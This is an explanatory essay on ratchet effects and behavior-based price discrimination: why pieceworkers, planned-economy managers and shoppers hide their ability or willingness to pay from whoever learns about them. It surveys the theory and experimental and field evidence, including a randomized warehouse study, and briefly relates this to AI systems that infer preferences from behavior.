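# Ratchet effects and behavior-based price discrimination as precedents for hiding preferences from AI systems that learn

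## What do a worker who slows down and a shopper who waits have in common?

In economics, the ratchet effect occurs when people hold back today because good performance would make their later terms worse. The best-known examples are workers on piece rates (pay per unit produced) and factory managers under central planning. Behavior-based price discrimination, which means charging a customer a price that depends on what he bought or declined before, gives buyers a similar reason to hold back. In both cases, people hide what they can do or what they want from whoever is learning about them. Until recently that was an employer, a planner or a shop, but now it can also be an AI system.

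Mathewson (1931), in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, gathered accounts from American workers who had no union. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes two of them. In the first, pieceworkers in one department of a large tire-building plant raised their earnings to $12 a day. An employee there said, "The rate was immediately cut." The workers concluded that the plant would pay at most $7 a day for the job, and they kept to that amount. The employee said it would be "possible for us to do much more but we are careful not ..." In the second, a woman who had held many kinds of job said she had learned that the more superiors find they can get, the more they expect, and that her only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity."

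Her account is the clearer of the two. If the tire plant really refused to pay anyone more than $7, stopping at $7 would take no foresight, since extra tires would earn nothing. But the word "careful" suggests a worry that another good week would bring another cut. Charness and colleagues read these cases that way, with more output bringing a short-term gain and then a lower rate or a higher quota.

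Suppose a shopper would pay up to $20 for a bag of coffee every month. An online store offers him one at $15, which he thinks is fair, but he leaves without buying. He suspects that the store tracks its visitors and will raise his price next month if he buys without hesitating, or give him a discount if he walks away. His suspicion is reasonable. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) gives the example of an internet store that recognizes returning customers by cookies, and lists mobile telephone service, magazine subscriptions and credit cards among the markets where firms use purchase history this way. Porat's *Bargaining with Algorithms* reports recent empirical findings that people's searches, browsing and purchases predict what they will pay better than fixed characteristics or group membership do. In the theoretical model from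 *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, a buyer who values the good highly will often reject a high price to conceal that he does.

### The vocabulary

Economists describe both scenes in the same terms. The *principal* is the party that sets the terms, so the tire plant or the store. The *agent* is the party that acts under them, the pieceworker or the shopper. The agent's *type* is what he knows about himself and the principal does not: how many tires he could build in a day without exhausting himself, or the $20 that the shopper would pay at most. (Sometimes the hidden fact is about the job and not the person. The plant cut the rate for the work of a whole department, so it may have learned less about any one worker's talent than about how fast anybody could build a tire.)

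Types *separate* when they act differently, so that each action reveals the type of the person who took it. They *pool* when they act alike and the principal learns nothing. If the fast tire builders stop at $7 along with the slow ones, they pool, and the foreman cannot tell from the day's count who could have done more. A shopper who buys at $15 separates himself from everyone who would have paid only $12.

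*Commitment* is the principal's ability to bind itself to how it will use what it learns. A plant has it if it can promise never to cut the rate and the workers have good reason to believe the promise. The *outside option* is what the agent gets by leaving, such as a job with another tire maker or a bag of coffee from another shop. The *discount factor* is the weight an agent gives to a later payoff relative to the same payoff now, usually a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, the shopper counts a dollar saved next month as 90 cents today. In two-period models, the number often also represents how much of the relationship lies ahead, so some of these models allow values that would imply implausible patience or impatience if read as a monthly interest rate.

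Finally, a *dynamic incentive* is the effect of today's action on tomorrow's terms, rather than on today's pay or price. At the tire plant, the piece rate encouraged workers to produce more, while the fear of a lower rate encouraged them to produce less. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the same tension for an enterprise with production targets, which must weigh the reward for doing well now against the more ambitious target that will follow.

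### Three steps

Stripped of tires and coffee, the two cases have this in common:

1. The agent has a private trait that lasts. The tire builder will be as fast next month as he is now, and the shopper will still like coffee.
2. He takes an action that reveals the trait, at least in part. He builds a certain number of tires, or he accepts or refuses a price.
3. The principal sets later terms that depend on what the action revealed, and the terms are worse for an agent who has shown himself able or keen.

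The word "lasts" matters in the first step because if the shopper's taste for coffee changed at random from month to month, the store would learn nothing from a purchase today about what to charge him later.

Economists who work on these problems treat them as the same kind of problem. In *Progressive Learning*, Acharya and Ortner (2017) describe a long relationship between an agent with persistent private information and a principal who cannot commit to long-term contracts, and they count both labor contracts and repeated dealings between a buyer and a seller as applications. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas use the name "ratchet effect" for buyers who face a higher price after a purchase reveals their willingness to pay. They take the name from *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, in which Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) study a central planner who revises a firm's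 incentive scheme after seeing how much the firm produced. Managers who foresee the revision underproduce. Freixas and colleagues thought the point likely applied far beyond planned economies, since the principal learns over time in almost any long relationship with hidden information.

Without the third step, there is no reason to hide. Suppose that next month the store will charge the shopper $20 if he buys at $15 this month, and $12 if he does not. The coffee is worth $20 to him, so if he buys now, he gains $5 today and nothing next month. If he declines, he gains nothing today and $8 next month, which is worth $7.20 to him now at a discount factor of 0.9. So he declines, though he would gladly buy at $15 if his choice did not affect next month's price.

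Now suppose that the store cannot tell its earlier buyers from anyone else. It has to charge everyone the same price next month, and as long as the shopper is one customer among many, his own purchase does not affect that price. He therefore gains the same amount next month whether or not he buys today. Buying today gains him another $5, so he buys. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas use this case as their benchmark, in which the seller does not recognize its customers and people buy whenever the good is worth more to them than it costs.

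The same holds for work. Charness and colleagues point out that when a worker and a firm deal with each other only once, and the pay is acceptable to both talented and less talented workers, the talented ones produce more. Their output fully reveals which type they are, but this doesn't harm them because the firm won't set their pay again.

People in these cases hide information because they expect it to be used against them, not because they value privacy for its own sake. A pieceworker may be happy for the foreman to know how fast he is if nothing follows from it. But workers who believe their plant would cut the rate will hold back, even if it has never done so and never intends to. Workers who fail to foresee a coming cut will work at full speed and regret it later, as the tire builders apparently did the first time.

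The third step can also benefit the agent, and then he has a reason to exaggerate. Charness and colleagues mention related "career concerns" models, in which outside employers watch a worker's early performance. In these models, workers can put in too much effort early in their careers, whereas in ratchet models they put in too little. The general term for choosing an action partly for what it will teach the observer is *strategic revelation*, which the pieceworker and the shopper both practice by hiding.

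### Two things that look similar

The phrase "ratchet effect" is also used in the study of public spending. In an Econlib article, Robert Higgs applies it to the way governments grow in wars and depressions and then shrink only part of the way back. New York City's rent controls, for instance, date from the Second World War. *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961) had called a similar pattern the "displacement effect". Both uses of "ratchet" refer to a toothed wheel that turns only one way, but Higgs's account does not involve concealment. In the incentive problem, people who expect their target to be raised may hide what they are capable of.

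Economists who study incentives use the term "ratchet effect" in slightly different ways. Weitzman's "ratchet principle" is the planner's rule for setting targets, whereas Fudenberg and Villas-Boas mean the harm to a buyer who has revealed his preferences. Freixas and colleagues apply the term even when the firm does reveal its productivity, because the planner may have had to offer a more expensive scheme to get that information. From here on, "ratchet effect" means the holding back itself.

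Waiting for a sale is easier to confuse with hiding, because the two can look identical from the outside. Suppose our shopper also wants a coffee grinder. He needs only one, and it is worth $20 to him. It costs $15 today, and the store has announced that it will cost $12 next month. He gains $5 if he buys now and $8 if he waits a month, which is worth $7.20 in today's terms, so he waits. He refused the coffee over the same numbers, but this time he is hiding nothing. If the store kept no record of who bought what, he would buy the coffee today but still wait for the grinder, because the sale price is open to everyone and he will never buy a second grinder for the store to overcharge him on. Acharya and Ortner make this point about the theory of durable goods (things that people buy once and keep), where questions about revealing information over time do not arise because each buyer deals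 with the seller only once.

The line between hiding and bargain hunting is less clear in practice. A seller of grinders who has announced no sale may still cut the price after the keenest customers have bought, having inferred that the remaining ones are less keen. The seller has learned about the group, but no single buyer pays more later for having been identified. The coffee shopper is also partly a bargain hunter, since he refuses $15 both to escape the $20 price and to get the $12 one. His refusal still counts as hiding because the $12 price is only for people with no purchase on record. Both motives can lead a customer to turn down a fair price, so a researcher who observes only the delay cannot tell which motive caused it. Much of the evidence on real buyers has this ambiguity.

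### Where AI comes in

A *learner*, meaning an AI system that infers what a person wants or can do from their actions and adapts to it, is in roughly the position of the plant or the store. The pieceworker and the shopper pursue what they want over the whole relationship, but their individual actions misrepresent it in a predictable direction. Designers of learners usually assume instead that people act on their preferences, perhaps with some random error, so that somebody who skips a song dislikes it and somebody who refuses a price finds it too high. A learner built on that assumption would infer from the shopper's refusals that coffee is worth less than $15 to him, and further refusals would only make it more confident. Whether people have any reason to mislead a learner this way depends on the third step. A system that sets prices for a seller or targets for an employer can clearly give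 them one. It is much less clear that a system whose only aim is to help its user does so, a situation researchers formalize as an "assistance game".

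## Why does it pay a worker to hold back?

A bonus for beating a target is worth less than it seems if higher output also raises later targets. Weitzman calculated how much less for an enterprise under central planning.

### A target that follows output

Suppose a factory manager earns a bonus b for every unit above his yearly target and loses b for every unit below it. After each year, the planner moves the target toward actual output by a fraction λ (lambda) of the gap. If λ is 0.25 and the factory beats its target by 100 units, next year's target goes up by 25. The manager discounts later income at an interest rate r.

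Now he produces one extra unit this year and leaves his output in all later years as it was. He gains b at once. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs him λb. The year after, the target is still higher than it would have been, but by less: he overshot the raised target by a smaller margin, so the planner's next increase was smaller too. What remains of the rise is λ(1−λ), then λ(1−λ)², and so on. Discounted to today, the losses add up to

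bλ/(1+r) + bλ(1−λ)/(1+r)² + bλ(1−λ)²/(1+r)³ + … = b·λ/(r+λ)

and subtracting them from the b he gained leaves

b − b·λ/(r+λ) = b·r/(r+λ).

With r = 0.05 and λ = 0.25, the manager's effective incentive is one sixth of b. A 6-ruble bonus therefore motivates the manager only as much as a 1-ruble bonus would if the target were fixed.

If we ignore interest, the later losses add up to exactly b. The bonus is in effect a loan, which the planner takes back through higher targets, and the manager keeps only the interest. A smaller λ helps him by slowing the repayment, but the total he repays is the same. More frequent reviews leave him worse off. If the planner makes the same one-quarter adjustment to the target every month instead of every year, the interest rate per period falls to about 0.4 percent, and the bonus is worth less than 2 percent of its face value to him.

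How far the manager slows down depends on what effort costs him. Say that producing e units costs him 0.005e² and that the bonus is 1 per unit. The cost of one more unit is then 0.01e, so with a fixed target he stops at 100 units, where that cost reaches 1. With the moving target he stops where it reaches one sixth, at about 17 units. (The cost function is a convenient one, and no factory need have lost this much.)

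The manager in this calculation would hold back even if the planner knew exactly what the factory could produce, because the rule raises the target regardless. A planner who was sure to follow the rule could offset this by paying six times the bonus, but the manager's income would then vary six times as much between good and bad years. Weitzman took the revision rule as given and assumed that the planner was bound by it. Freixas and colleagues thought this left out something important, because in their view real planners mostly avoided committing themselves to a rule.

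Planners and firms have a sensible reason to revise targets, because they learn from seeing output. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) describes a widely used scheme in which the firm measures a worker's output against a target rate and pays a piece-rate bonus on the result. Workers know more than the firm about how hard a task is, so the firm is tempted to set the next target rate by their current speed. In Weitzman's scheme, a higher target reduces the manager's total bonus, but each further unit still earns b. When the firm measures output against the target, a higher target can also reduce what each later unit earns, so a worker who was fast last month has less reason to be fast this month. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* discusses the same problem when a firm installs new equipment. It is efficient to adjust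 the standard once everyone has seen what the machine can do, but workers who expect the adjustment have less reason to show it.

### When only the worker knows his ability

In the hidden-information models, the principal draws conclusions from what the agent did and sets whatever later terms suit it best, rather than following a fixed rule. The model in Charness and colleagues is simple enough to work through by hand.

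A worker keeps everything he produces, worth 1 per unit, and pays the firm a fixed fee. In the experiment, the fee was rent for a food stand on a campus. Few real employers charge such a fee, but a base wage with a minimum quota has the same effect, and a higher quota works like a higher fee. Producing e units costs an able worker 0.005e² in effort and a less able worker 0.010e². The able worker does best to produce 100 units, which cost him 50 and leave a surplus of 50 before the fee. The less able worker does best to produce 50, which cost him 25 and leave 25. Each worker's surplus is the most the firm could charge him before he walked away.

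Now suppose there are two stages, and the fee is 25 until the firm finds out that the worker is able, and 50 after that. If an able worker shows his ability by producing 100 in the first stage, he earns 50 − 25 = 25. The firm then charges him 50 in the second stage, and he earns nothing. If he produces only 50 in the first stage, his costs are 12.5, so he earns 50 − 12.5 − 25 = 12.5. The firm takes him for a less able worker, or at least can't tell, and charges 25 again. In the second stage he has no later fee to keep low, so he produces 100 and earns 25.

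By hiding, he therefore gives up 12.5 now and gains 25 later. If w is the weight of the second stage relative to the first, he hides when 25w is greater than 12.5, or w is greater than one half. This weight is a discount factor in the broad sense. Charness and colleagues, citing Weitzman, point out that the choice depends on how much of the future is still at stake, and that the number of periods matters little in itself.

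The less able worker doesn't have this choice, because producing 100 units would cost him 100 and leave him nothing to pay the fee with. But an able worker can hide only because less able workers also produce 50 units. When the firm sees 50 units, it knows the worker may be able. It could charge a fee of 50, which only an able worker would accept, or 25, which either type would accept. Charness and colleagues made one worker in three able. If all the able workers hide, a fee of 50 brings in about 16.7 on average, so the firm does better charging 25. If more than half of the workers were able, the firm would charge 50, and hiding would gain the able workers nothing.

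The example above simplifies the fees in the actual experiment, which were lower. The first-stage fee was always 15. In the second stage, which counted double, the firm chose between a fee of 30 and a fee of 66, or 15 and 33 for each unit of time. An able worker could expect 35 + 34 = 69 if he revealed himself and 22.5 + 70 = 92.5 if he hid. Charness and colleagues left both sides a share of the surplus, partly because people tend to refuse offers that leave them with nothing, which would have made the result harder to interpret. Sharing the surplus also weakens the motive to hide. At these fees hiding gains 18 per unit of second-stage weight instead of 25, so it pays only if the second stage weighs at least about 0.7 times as much as the first. The experiment's weight of 2 was well above that. Charness and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium in which the able workers hide,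 and none in which they all reveal themselves for certain.

### Who loses, and why a promise doesn't help

With the simpler fees and two equally long stages, an able worker and his firm earn the following in total:

| What happens | Able worker | Firm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| He shows his ability, and the fee rises to 50 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| He hides, and the fee stays at 25 | 37.5 | 50 | 87.5 |
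| He shows his ability, and the fee rises only to 35 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Hiding wastes 12.5. The firm would like the outcome in the top row, but an able worker who foresees it will hide. If the firm could commit to raising the fee no higher than 35, he would produce 100 from the start, and both would be better off than when he hides. But after the first stage, the firm knows that he is able and would accept any fee up to 50, and only its promise keeps the fee at 35. If he doubts that promise, he hides, and the firm earns 50 instead of 60.

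Freixas and colleagues point out that being able to commit never leaves a principal worse off, since it could always commit to what it would have done anyway. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, find that the best commitment is to offer the same scheme in both periods. The principal learns the agent's type in the first period but doesn't use it in the second, so the ratchet effect disappears.

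Freixas and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why central planners don't commit to a long-term scheme. A planner may not see the benefit. He may be free to change any scheme he has announced, or his successor may not feel bound by it. Long-term plans for thousands of enterprises are expensive to draw up. The planner will also learn other things in the meantime, such as what the product is now worth, and a binding plan would have to specify in advance how he will respond to each of them. Laffont and Tirole add that a government can't bind the next one, and that in private firms nobody can write a contract for tasks and technologies that don't exist yet. Someone must have discretion over those, and he can use it against the people who have shown what they can do. I think this last point is the most troublesome, because the discretion is useful and a firm would not want to give all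 of it up.

### Paying for the truth in advance

A firm that can't make a believable promise about the second stage could pay able workers to reveal their ability in the first. With two equally long stages, an able worker gets 37.5 by hiding. The firm can match that by cutting the first-stage fee to 12.5 for anyone who produces 100 units, which leaves him 37.5 in the first stage and nothing in the second. The less able worker won't be tempted, because the effort of producing 100 units would cancel out everything they bring in, and he would still owe the fee.

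If the second stage is twice as long, this stops working. Hiding now earns the able worker 12.5 + 50 = 62.5, so the firm has to waive the fee and also pay him 12.5 to match that. But then a less able worker can also produce 100 units, break even on them, keep the 12.5 and quit before the firm charges him the higher fee. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, call this the "take-the-money-and-run" strategy.

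The planner in Freixas and colleagues' model faces a similar choice. The agent is a firm, either productive or unproductive, and the planner pays it a lump sum plus a bonus per unit. A productive firm compares what it loses now by producing as little as an unproductive one with what it gains later if the planner remains in doubt. All productive firms hide when the loss is small enough, none do when it is large enough, and in between they hide some of the time. If they always hid in this middle range, the planner would stay suspicious of low output and offer terms too poor to make hiding worthwhile. If they never hid, low output would convince him that a firm was unproductive, and he would offer terms generous enough to tempt productive firms to hide. So they hide just often enough to make hiding and revealing equally profitable.

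The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first-period bonus, since a firm that holds back then gives up more. In what Freixas and colleagues call the well-behaved case, where a higher bonus always has this effect, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the best bonus for a single period. The planner can also deter imitation by setting first-period terms so poor that an unproductive firm shuts down, even though it has nothing to hide. A productive firm that wants to pass for an unproductive one then has to shut down too. For some values of the model's parameters, this is the planner's best policy, even though he would keep both kinds of firm running if he dealt with them only once.

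### Why full separation is so hard

The firm's task is harder than an example with two widely separated types suggests. Suppose workers come in every degree of ability, so that one worker's best output is 100, another's is 99, another's is 98, and so on down. With the same kind of cost function, each worker's surplus is half his best output, and the firm charges him all of it once it knows his type.

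If the best worker makes 99 units instead of 100, he loses only 0.005 today, because small changes near the best output hardly matter. But the firm now mistakes him for the next most productive worker and charges him 49.5 in the second stage instead of 50. He gains 0.5, a hundred times what he lost. If he makes 90 units, he loses 0.5 and gains 5, and if he makes 50, he loses 12.5 and gains 25, as before. The loss grows with the square of the shortfall, while the gain grows only in proportion to it, so even a worker who cares very little about the future benefits from a small enough shortfall.

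A premium for honesty doesn't solve this. To keep the best worker at 100 units, the firm would have to pay him about 0.5 extra. The worker whose best output is 99 can also make 100 and would lose only about 0.005 by doing so, before counting the premium, so he makes 100, takes the premium and leaves.

Laffont and Tirole prove the general result for a regulator who pays a firm to carry out a public project in each of two periods. The project's cost is β − e, where β is the firm's natural cost level and e is its effort. The regulator sees the cost but neither of its parts, and β can lie anywhere in a range. No first-period scheme has an equilibrium in which the firm's choice always reveals β, because the firm must not gain by passing for one with a slightly different β. Passing for one with a slightly higher β saves the firm that much effort in the second period, so its first-period payoff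 must fall by at least the discount factor for each unit of exaggeration. Its first-period payoff also must not rise when it passes for one with a slightly lower β. But a payoff that changes smoothly and falls in one direction must rise in the other, so no scheme can meet both requirements.

This rules out only full separation. The regulator may still learn something, for instance which band of efficiency a firm belongs to, if all firms within a band produce at the same cost. Laffont and Tirole's working paper of the same title (1985) shows that when the cost of effort is quadratic, the cost levels of different bands must be a minimum distance apart, and that this distance grows with the discount factor. Full separation also fails with a finite number of types instead of a continuous range, if that number is large and costs are confined to a given range.

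When the regulator is already fairly sure how efficient the firm is, his best first-period policy accepts a great deal of pooling. One simple way to do this is to give every firm the same cost target. In an example in the working paper, efficient firms then coast, but the least efficient ones work harder than they would if the regulator knew everything, because he sets a demanding target to limit the coasting. Average effort, measured by how burdensome the last bit of it is, is the same as it would be with commitment. So a ratchet effect may lead able people to do too little and less able people to do too much without lowering average effort.

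A longer relationship can make things worse. Ekmekci and colleagues report that Gerardi and Maestri extended the model to an unlimited number of periods and found that pooling is the only equilibrium outcome when both sides are very patient and inefficient agents are not too rare.

### When other employers are watching

Unlike in these models, the agent's outside option in career-concerns models depends on what he has just shown he can do, because other employers bid for him. Laffont and Tirole compare their model with an early one of this kind by Holmström. In Holmström's model, neither the worker nor anyone else knows his ability at first. His pay can't depend directly on his current output, but a competitive market sets his later pay by his past performance.

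Such a worker puts in extra hours because good results make him look able. Employers know that everyone does this and allow for it when they judge his results, so on average they aren't fooled. But he keeps working the extra hours because, if he stopped, employers would still make that allowance and underestimate his ability. As a result, people can work more than their output is worth. Laffont and Tirole write that Holmström's agent tries to prove that he is efficient, while the agent in their own model may try to prove that he isn't.

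Many jobs give a worker both a reason to hold back and a reason to work fast. Freixas and colleagues mention the fast and eager typist who is soon overloaded with work. If her employer is the only one who knows how fast she is, she would do well to slow down. But if another employer also knows and would pay her more, she may do better to type faster.

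## Do workers really hold back?

Other observers besides Mathewson heard workers say that they held back. Roy (1952), in *Quota restriction and goldbricking in a machine shop*, described machine operators who worked below their ability so that their pay terms would not get worse later. Abeler and colleagues, who review this literature, mention similar accounts from piece-rate jobs as far back as the late nineteenth century. The workers in these accounts felt badly treated. Their employers often cut rates without warning and never raised them.

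Accounts like these show that some workers held back and knew why, but not how many did or how much more they would otherwise have produced. Mathewson collected cases of restriction, so a pieceworker who always worked as hard as he could would not be among them. The workers' motives are also hard to separate. Both Mathewson and Roy report that workers put pressure on each other, so a fast worker might slow down to keep the peace with his colleagues, whatever he expects the foreman to do.

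A clean test would compare workers who earn the same for today's output, but only some of whom will face harder terms later if they do well. Charness and colleagues explain that such comparisons are rare outside the laboratory because researchers have to measure what the worker knows that the firm doesn't, and how far the firm can commit itself. They must then vary these conditions or find a setting where they already vary.

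### Learning to hide in the laboratory

Chaudhuri (1998), in *The ratchet principle in a principal agent game with unknown costs*, had participants play principals and two types of agent for two periods. Charness and colleagues report little sign of a ratchet effect. Most agents revealed their type in the first period, even when a principal who knew it could use it against them. The principals often failed to use what they had learned, so agents had less reason to start hiding their type. Charness and colleagues suggest that the game may have been too complicated, and that players may have learned slowly because Chaudhuri gave them no real-life setting.

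Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, changed both. They told participants that they were central planners or firm managers, and reduced the game to two decisions. The manager chose how much to produce in the first period, and the planner chose the pay schedule for the second. The participants were Chinese students and real Chinese managers, playing for stakes that were high relative to their incomes. This time people did hold back, though they took a while to learn what revealing their type would cost them. Abeler and colleagues report that the students responded more strongly than the managers, even though the managers ran firms for a living. Cooper and colleagues thought the students' better education might explain the difference.

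Later laboratory studies, including those by Charness and colleagues and by Cardella and Depew (2018), also found people holding back. Abeler and colleagues noticed that the form of the later penalty might explain why Chaudhuri's participants did not. In his game, good performance changed what an agent would earn for each further unit. In the games of Cooper and colleagues and of Charness and colleagues, the principal took a larger sum and left the pay per unit alone, which is easier to foresee. The studies also differed in their settings and stakes, so comparing them is weak evidence by itself, but Abeler and colleagues went on to test the idea directly.

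### Farms, serfs and salespeople

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly had to look for holding back in records kept for other purposes. Allen and Lueck (1999) studied farmland, where a tenant may face worse terms after a good harvest, using data on cash-rent contracts and on contracts that give the landowner a share of the crop. Charness and colleagues report that Allen and Lueck found limited evidence of a ratchet effect within the share contracts and concluded that it could not explain why people chose one kind of contract over the other.

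Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The economic effects of the abolition of serfdom*, studied a harsher relationship, in which a Russian serf who produced more gave his landlord a reason to demand more. According to Abeler and colleagues, Markevich and Zhuravskaya concluded from historical productivity data that former serfs produced more after emancipation, once they no longer had to worry that high output would increase their obligations. The ratchet effect should have been strong here, because a serf could hardly take his labor elsewhere. But emancipation also changed much else in serfs' lives, so we cannot tell from the rise in output how much they had been holding back.

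*The dynamic effects of educational accountability* (Macartney, 2016) examined a bonus scheme for teachers that rewarded schools for improving each pupil's test scores. A high score in a lower grade made it harder to earn a bonus for the same pupil later. Macartney compared different types of school, controlling for other differences between schools and pupils, and found results consistent with a ratchet effect.

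The field studies most similar to the tire plant are small. *Piece-rate cuts and ratchet effects* (Shearer, 2022) studied 27 tree planters. Some faced a cut in their piece rate if they worked too fast, while others knew the rate would stay the same. The planters slowed down when a cut was possible. *A structural model of sales-force compensation dynamics* (Misra and Nair, 2011) found that the effort of 87 salespeople varied over time in a way consistent with trying to avoid tougher targets. *Incentives and ratcheting in a multiproduct firm* (Brahm and Poblete, 2018) experimentally changed the targets of 53 salespeople. Those whose supervisor had a history of raising targets after good results responded less.

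Some patterns that look like holding back may have other causes. *Target ratcheting and effort reduction* (Bouwens and Kroos, 2011) found that store managers who were on course to meet their annual target sold less in the last quarter, possibly because they feared a higher target the next year. But *The ratchet effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2022) criticizes this way of measuring whether managers hold back and points to several alternative explanations. For example, a manager who is already sure of his bonus might simply relax.

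### A warehouse that reset its targets

The largest randomized test took place in a warehouse where workers collect goods for online orders. Abeler and colleagues published it in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025. The workers scan each product before putting it into a delivery container, so the researchers could follow everyone's output minute by minute. Most of the workers had only a high-school education or its equivalent.

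At first the company paid only an hourly wage. Between December 2014 and March 2015, it introduced a weekly bonus based on target rates, one for each of 75 tasks. A worker who scanned 110 items an hour against a target of 100 earned 1.1 "standard hours" for each hour he worked. The bonus began at 26 standard hours a week and stopped growing at 44. Abeler and colleagues estimate that output rose by 12.5 percent, compared with a second warehouse whose incentive scheme did not change. This estimate is less secure than the experimental ones because the company did not introduce the bonus at random, but it suggests that the workers cared about the money.

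The company then wanted to adjust the target rates to the workers' recent speed, because new machines, new software and a changing mix of products kept altering how hard each task was. Using recent speed was a simple way to keep the targets current. Some managers had apparently not considered that workers might slow down as a result.

To find out, the researchers took each week's new hires, for 40 weeks, and randomly assigned them to one of two groups. There were 1,294 workers in all, Abeler and colleagues report, with 631 in the treatment group and 663 in the control group. In weeks 4 to 6, both groups had the same targets and could earn the same bonus. But the treated workers knew that their targets for weeks 7 to 9 would be halfway between their own speed in weeks 4 to 6 and the average speed of experienced workers. The control workers knew that their own speed in weeks 4 to 6 would not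 affect their later targets. (To be fair to both groups, the company applied the same rule to the control workers three weeks later.)

Suppose a treated worker scans 110 items an hour for 32 hours a week, when the target and the experienced workers' average are both 100. He earns a bonus on 9.2 standard hours a week in weeks 4 to 6. His target then rises to 105, and the same work earns him a bonus on only 7.5 standard hours a week in weeks 7 to 9. If he had scanned only 100 items an hour in weeks 4 to 6, he would have given up 3.2 standard hours a week in that period and gained 1.7 a week in weeks 7 to 9. So the higher target costs him about half of what his extra speed earned.

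A worker who understood this was in effect working for about half the bonus. Among workers similar to these new hires, output had risen by 10.5 percent when the company introduced the full bonus, so losing half the bonus might lower output by roughly 5 percent. Abeler and colleagues built a more careful model, which allows for workers who will leave before the new target arrives and for workers who like to do a good job whatever the pay. They calculated that a fully informed worker should have slowed down by at least 5.5 percent, according to the working paper, or 5 percent, according to the appendix to the published article.

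The model can also produce much larger slowdowns, around 70 percent, for values that the researchers consider reasonable. A worker who drops below 26 standard hours earns no bonus that week, so he may as well work slowly until his target falls. Few new hires seem likely to try this, so the 5 percent figure is the more useful benchmark.

The treated workers were 0.1 percent slower than the control workers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 percent slower to 1.0 percent faster. The difference was 0.2 percent in week 6 alone, when they had had the most time to think about it, and 0.5 percent among those who stayed to the end of week 9 and so had the most to gain from slowing down. None of these differences is statistically significant.

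Abeler and colleagues had earlier run a ten-month trial with the existing workforce. They randomly assigned 573 workers to a group whose average speed on each task set the next month's target for everybody, and 874 to a group whose speed did not affect it. The first group was 1.0 percent slower than the second, with a confidence interval from 2.1 percent slower to 0.2 percent faster.

A small response is less surprising in this trial, because one worker can hardly move a target that also depends on the speed of 150 others. Workers in smaller groups did hold back more. But even in the smallest quarter, where the equivalent of about five workers set the target, Abeler and colleagues found a difference of only about 2 percent.

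### Did they have good reasons not to slow down?

A new hire might understand the target rule and still keep working fast for fear of losing his job. The company told the researchers that it did not dismiss people for being slow. A worker could be 30 percent slower than average before anyone took notice, and he would then get more training. Dismissals were rare in the data, and slower workers were not significantly more likely to lose their jobs.

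But new hires may not have known or believed this. Abeler and colleagues therefore repeated their calculation for workers who would never slow down by more than 20 percent. Such workers should still have slowed down by at least 2.3 percent, which is more than the confidence interval allows. The calculation leaves out workers who worry that even a slight drop in speed will count against them, as people in their first weeks at a job might well do.

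Workers might also care little about a target three weeks away. The researchers had already weighted the later period at about 91 percent of the earlier one, because some workers would leave or work fewer hours. With a weight of only 60 percent, they still predicted a slowdown of at least 4 percent.

Perhaps the workers needed more time to learn. If they learned at all during the ten-month trial, they did so slowly. The difference between the groups started close to zero and reached 1.3 percent by the end, but the change over time was not statistically significant.

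If the control workers had suspected that the company would use their speed too, despite what it had said, both groups would have held back, and comparing them would not have revealed this. Abeler and colleagues reply that the company had said explicitly that it would not use the data, kept its promise, and had run a similar bonus scheme for years in another warehouse. This gave workers good reason to trust the company, but it does not prove that they did.

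The remaining explanation is that most workers didn't take the later targets into account. Abeler and colleagues call an incentive *opaque* when people overlook it in this way. The obvious test would have been to explain the incentive more clearly to some of the warehouse workers, but the company refused because it feared a large and damaging slowdown.

### The same workers, with a button to click

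The researchers turned to online experiments instead. After the ten-month trial, 430 of the warehouse workers agreed to click an on-screen button as often as they could in 90-second periods. They knew that outside researchers were running the experiment and would not share their answers with the company, so they had no reason to fear for their jobs. Any later consequences of their effort would now come within a few minutes.

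Some workers got a *complex* contract, similar to the one in the warehouse. Their target in the first period was 300 clicks. In the second, it was the average of their own first-period clicks and a number the computer drew from 285, 300 and 315. Others got a *simple* contract. Their target stayed at 300, but the researchers subtracted their first-period earnings from their second-period earnings. Both groups then went through the two periods again.

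Under the simple contract, first-period clicks earn nothing in the end, so workers who understand it should click as if they were unpaid. Workers in another group, which had two unpaid periods, still clicked 347 times on average. Workers with the simple contract clicked 337 times when they had a reason to hold back. Those with the complex contract clicked 440 times, not significantly different from the number for workers whose targets were fixed. Abeler and colleagues calculate that a fully informed worker would have clicked at most 397 times.

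Besides being clearer, the simple contract takes away everything a worker earns in the first period, while the complex one, like the target rule in the warehouse, takes away only about half. We would therefore expect even people who understood both contracts perfectly to slow down more under the simple one, so it is better to compare each group with what the model predicts for its own contract. Workers slowed down by as much as predicted under the simple contract, but by at most 42 percent of the predicted amount under the complex one.

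The researchers also asked workers how someone could make the most money over the last two periods. Three raters who did not know the hypothesis classified the answers. Only 19 percent of workers with the complex contract showed any awareness of a reason to click less at first, compared with 44 percent of those with the simple one. A typical answer from a worker with the complex contract was "Click fast!" Almost all of these workers had already spent months under changing targets in the warehouse, so experience there had not taught most of them to look for a reason to hold back.

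### Who notices?

The workers also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

With the complex contract, workers who got none or one of the questions right hardly slowed down, while those who got two or three right slowed down somewhat. With the simple contract, even the low scorers slowed down, and the high scorers slowed down much more. High scorers were also more likely to mention the dynamic incentive when the researchers asked about strategy.

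The test measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind, which seems to be the skill a worker needs here. The obvious answer is "work faster, earn more", and it is true of this week's bonus. Abeler and colleagues also measured whether workers could reason backward from the end of a game and whether they considered several decisions together, but neither predicted much. Workers with more years of schooling responded more strongly only under the simple contract.

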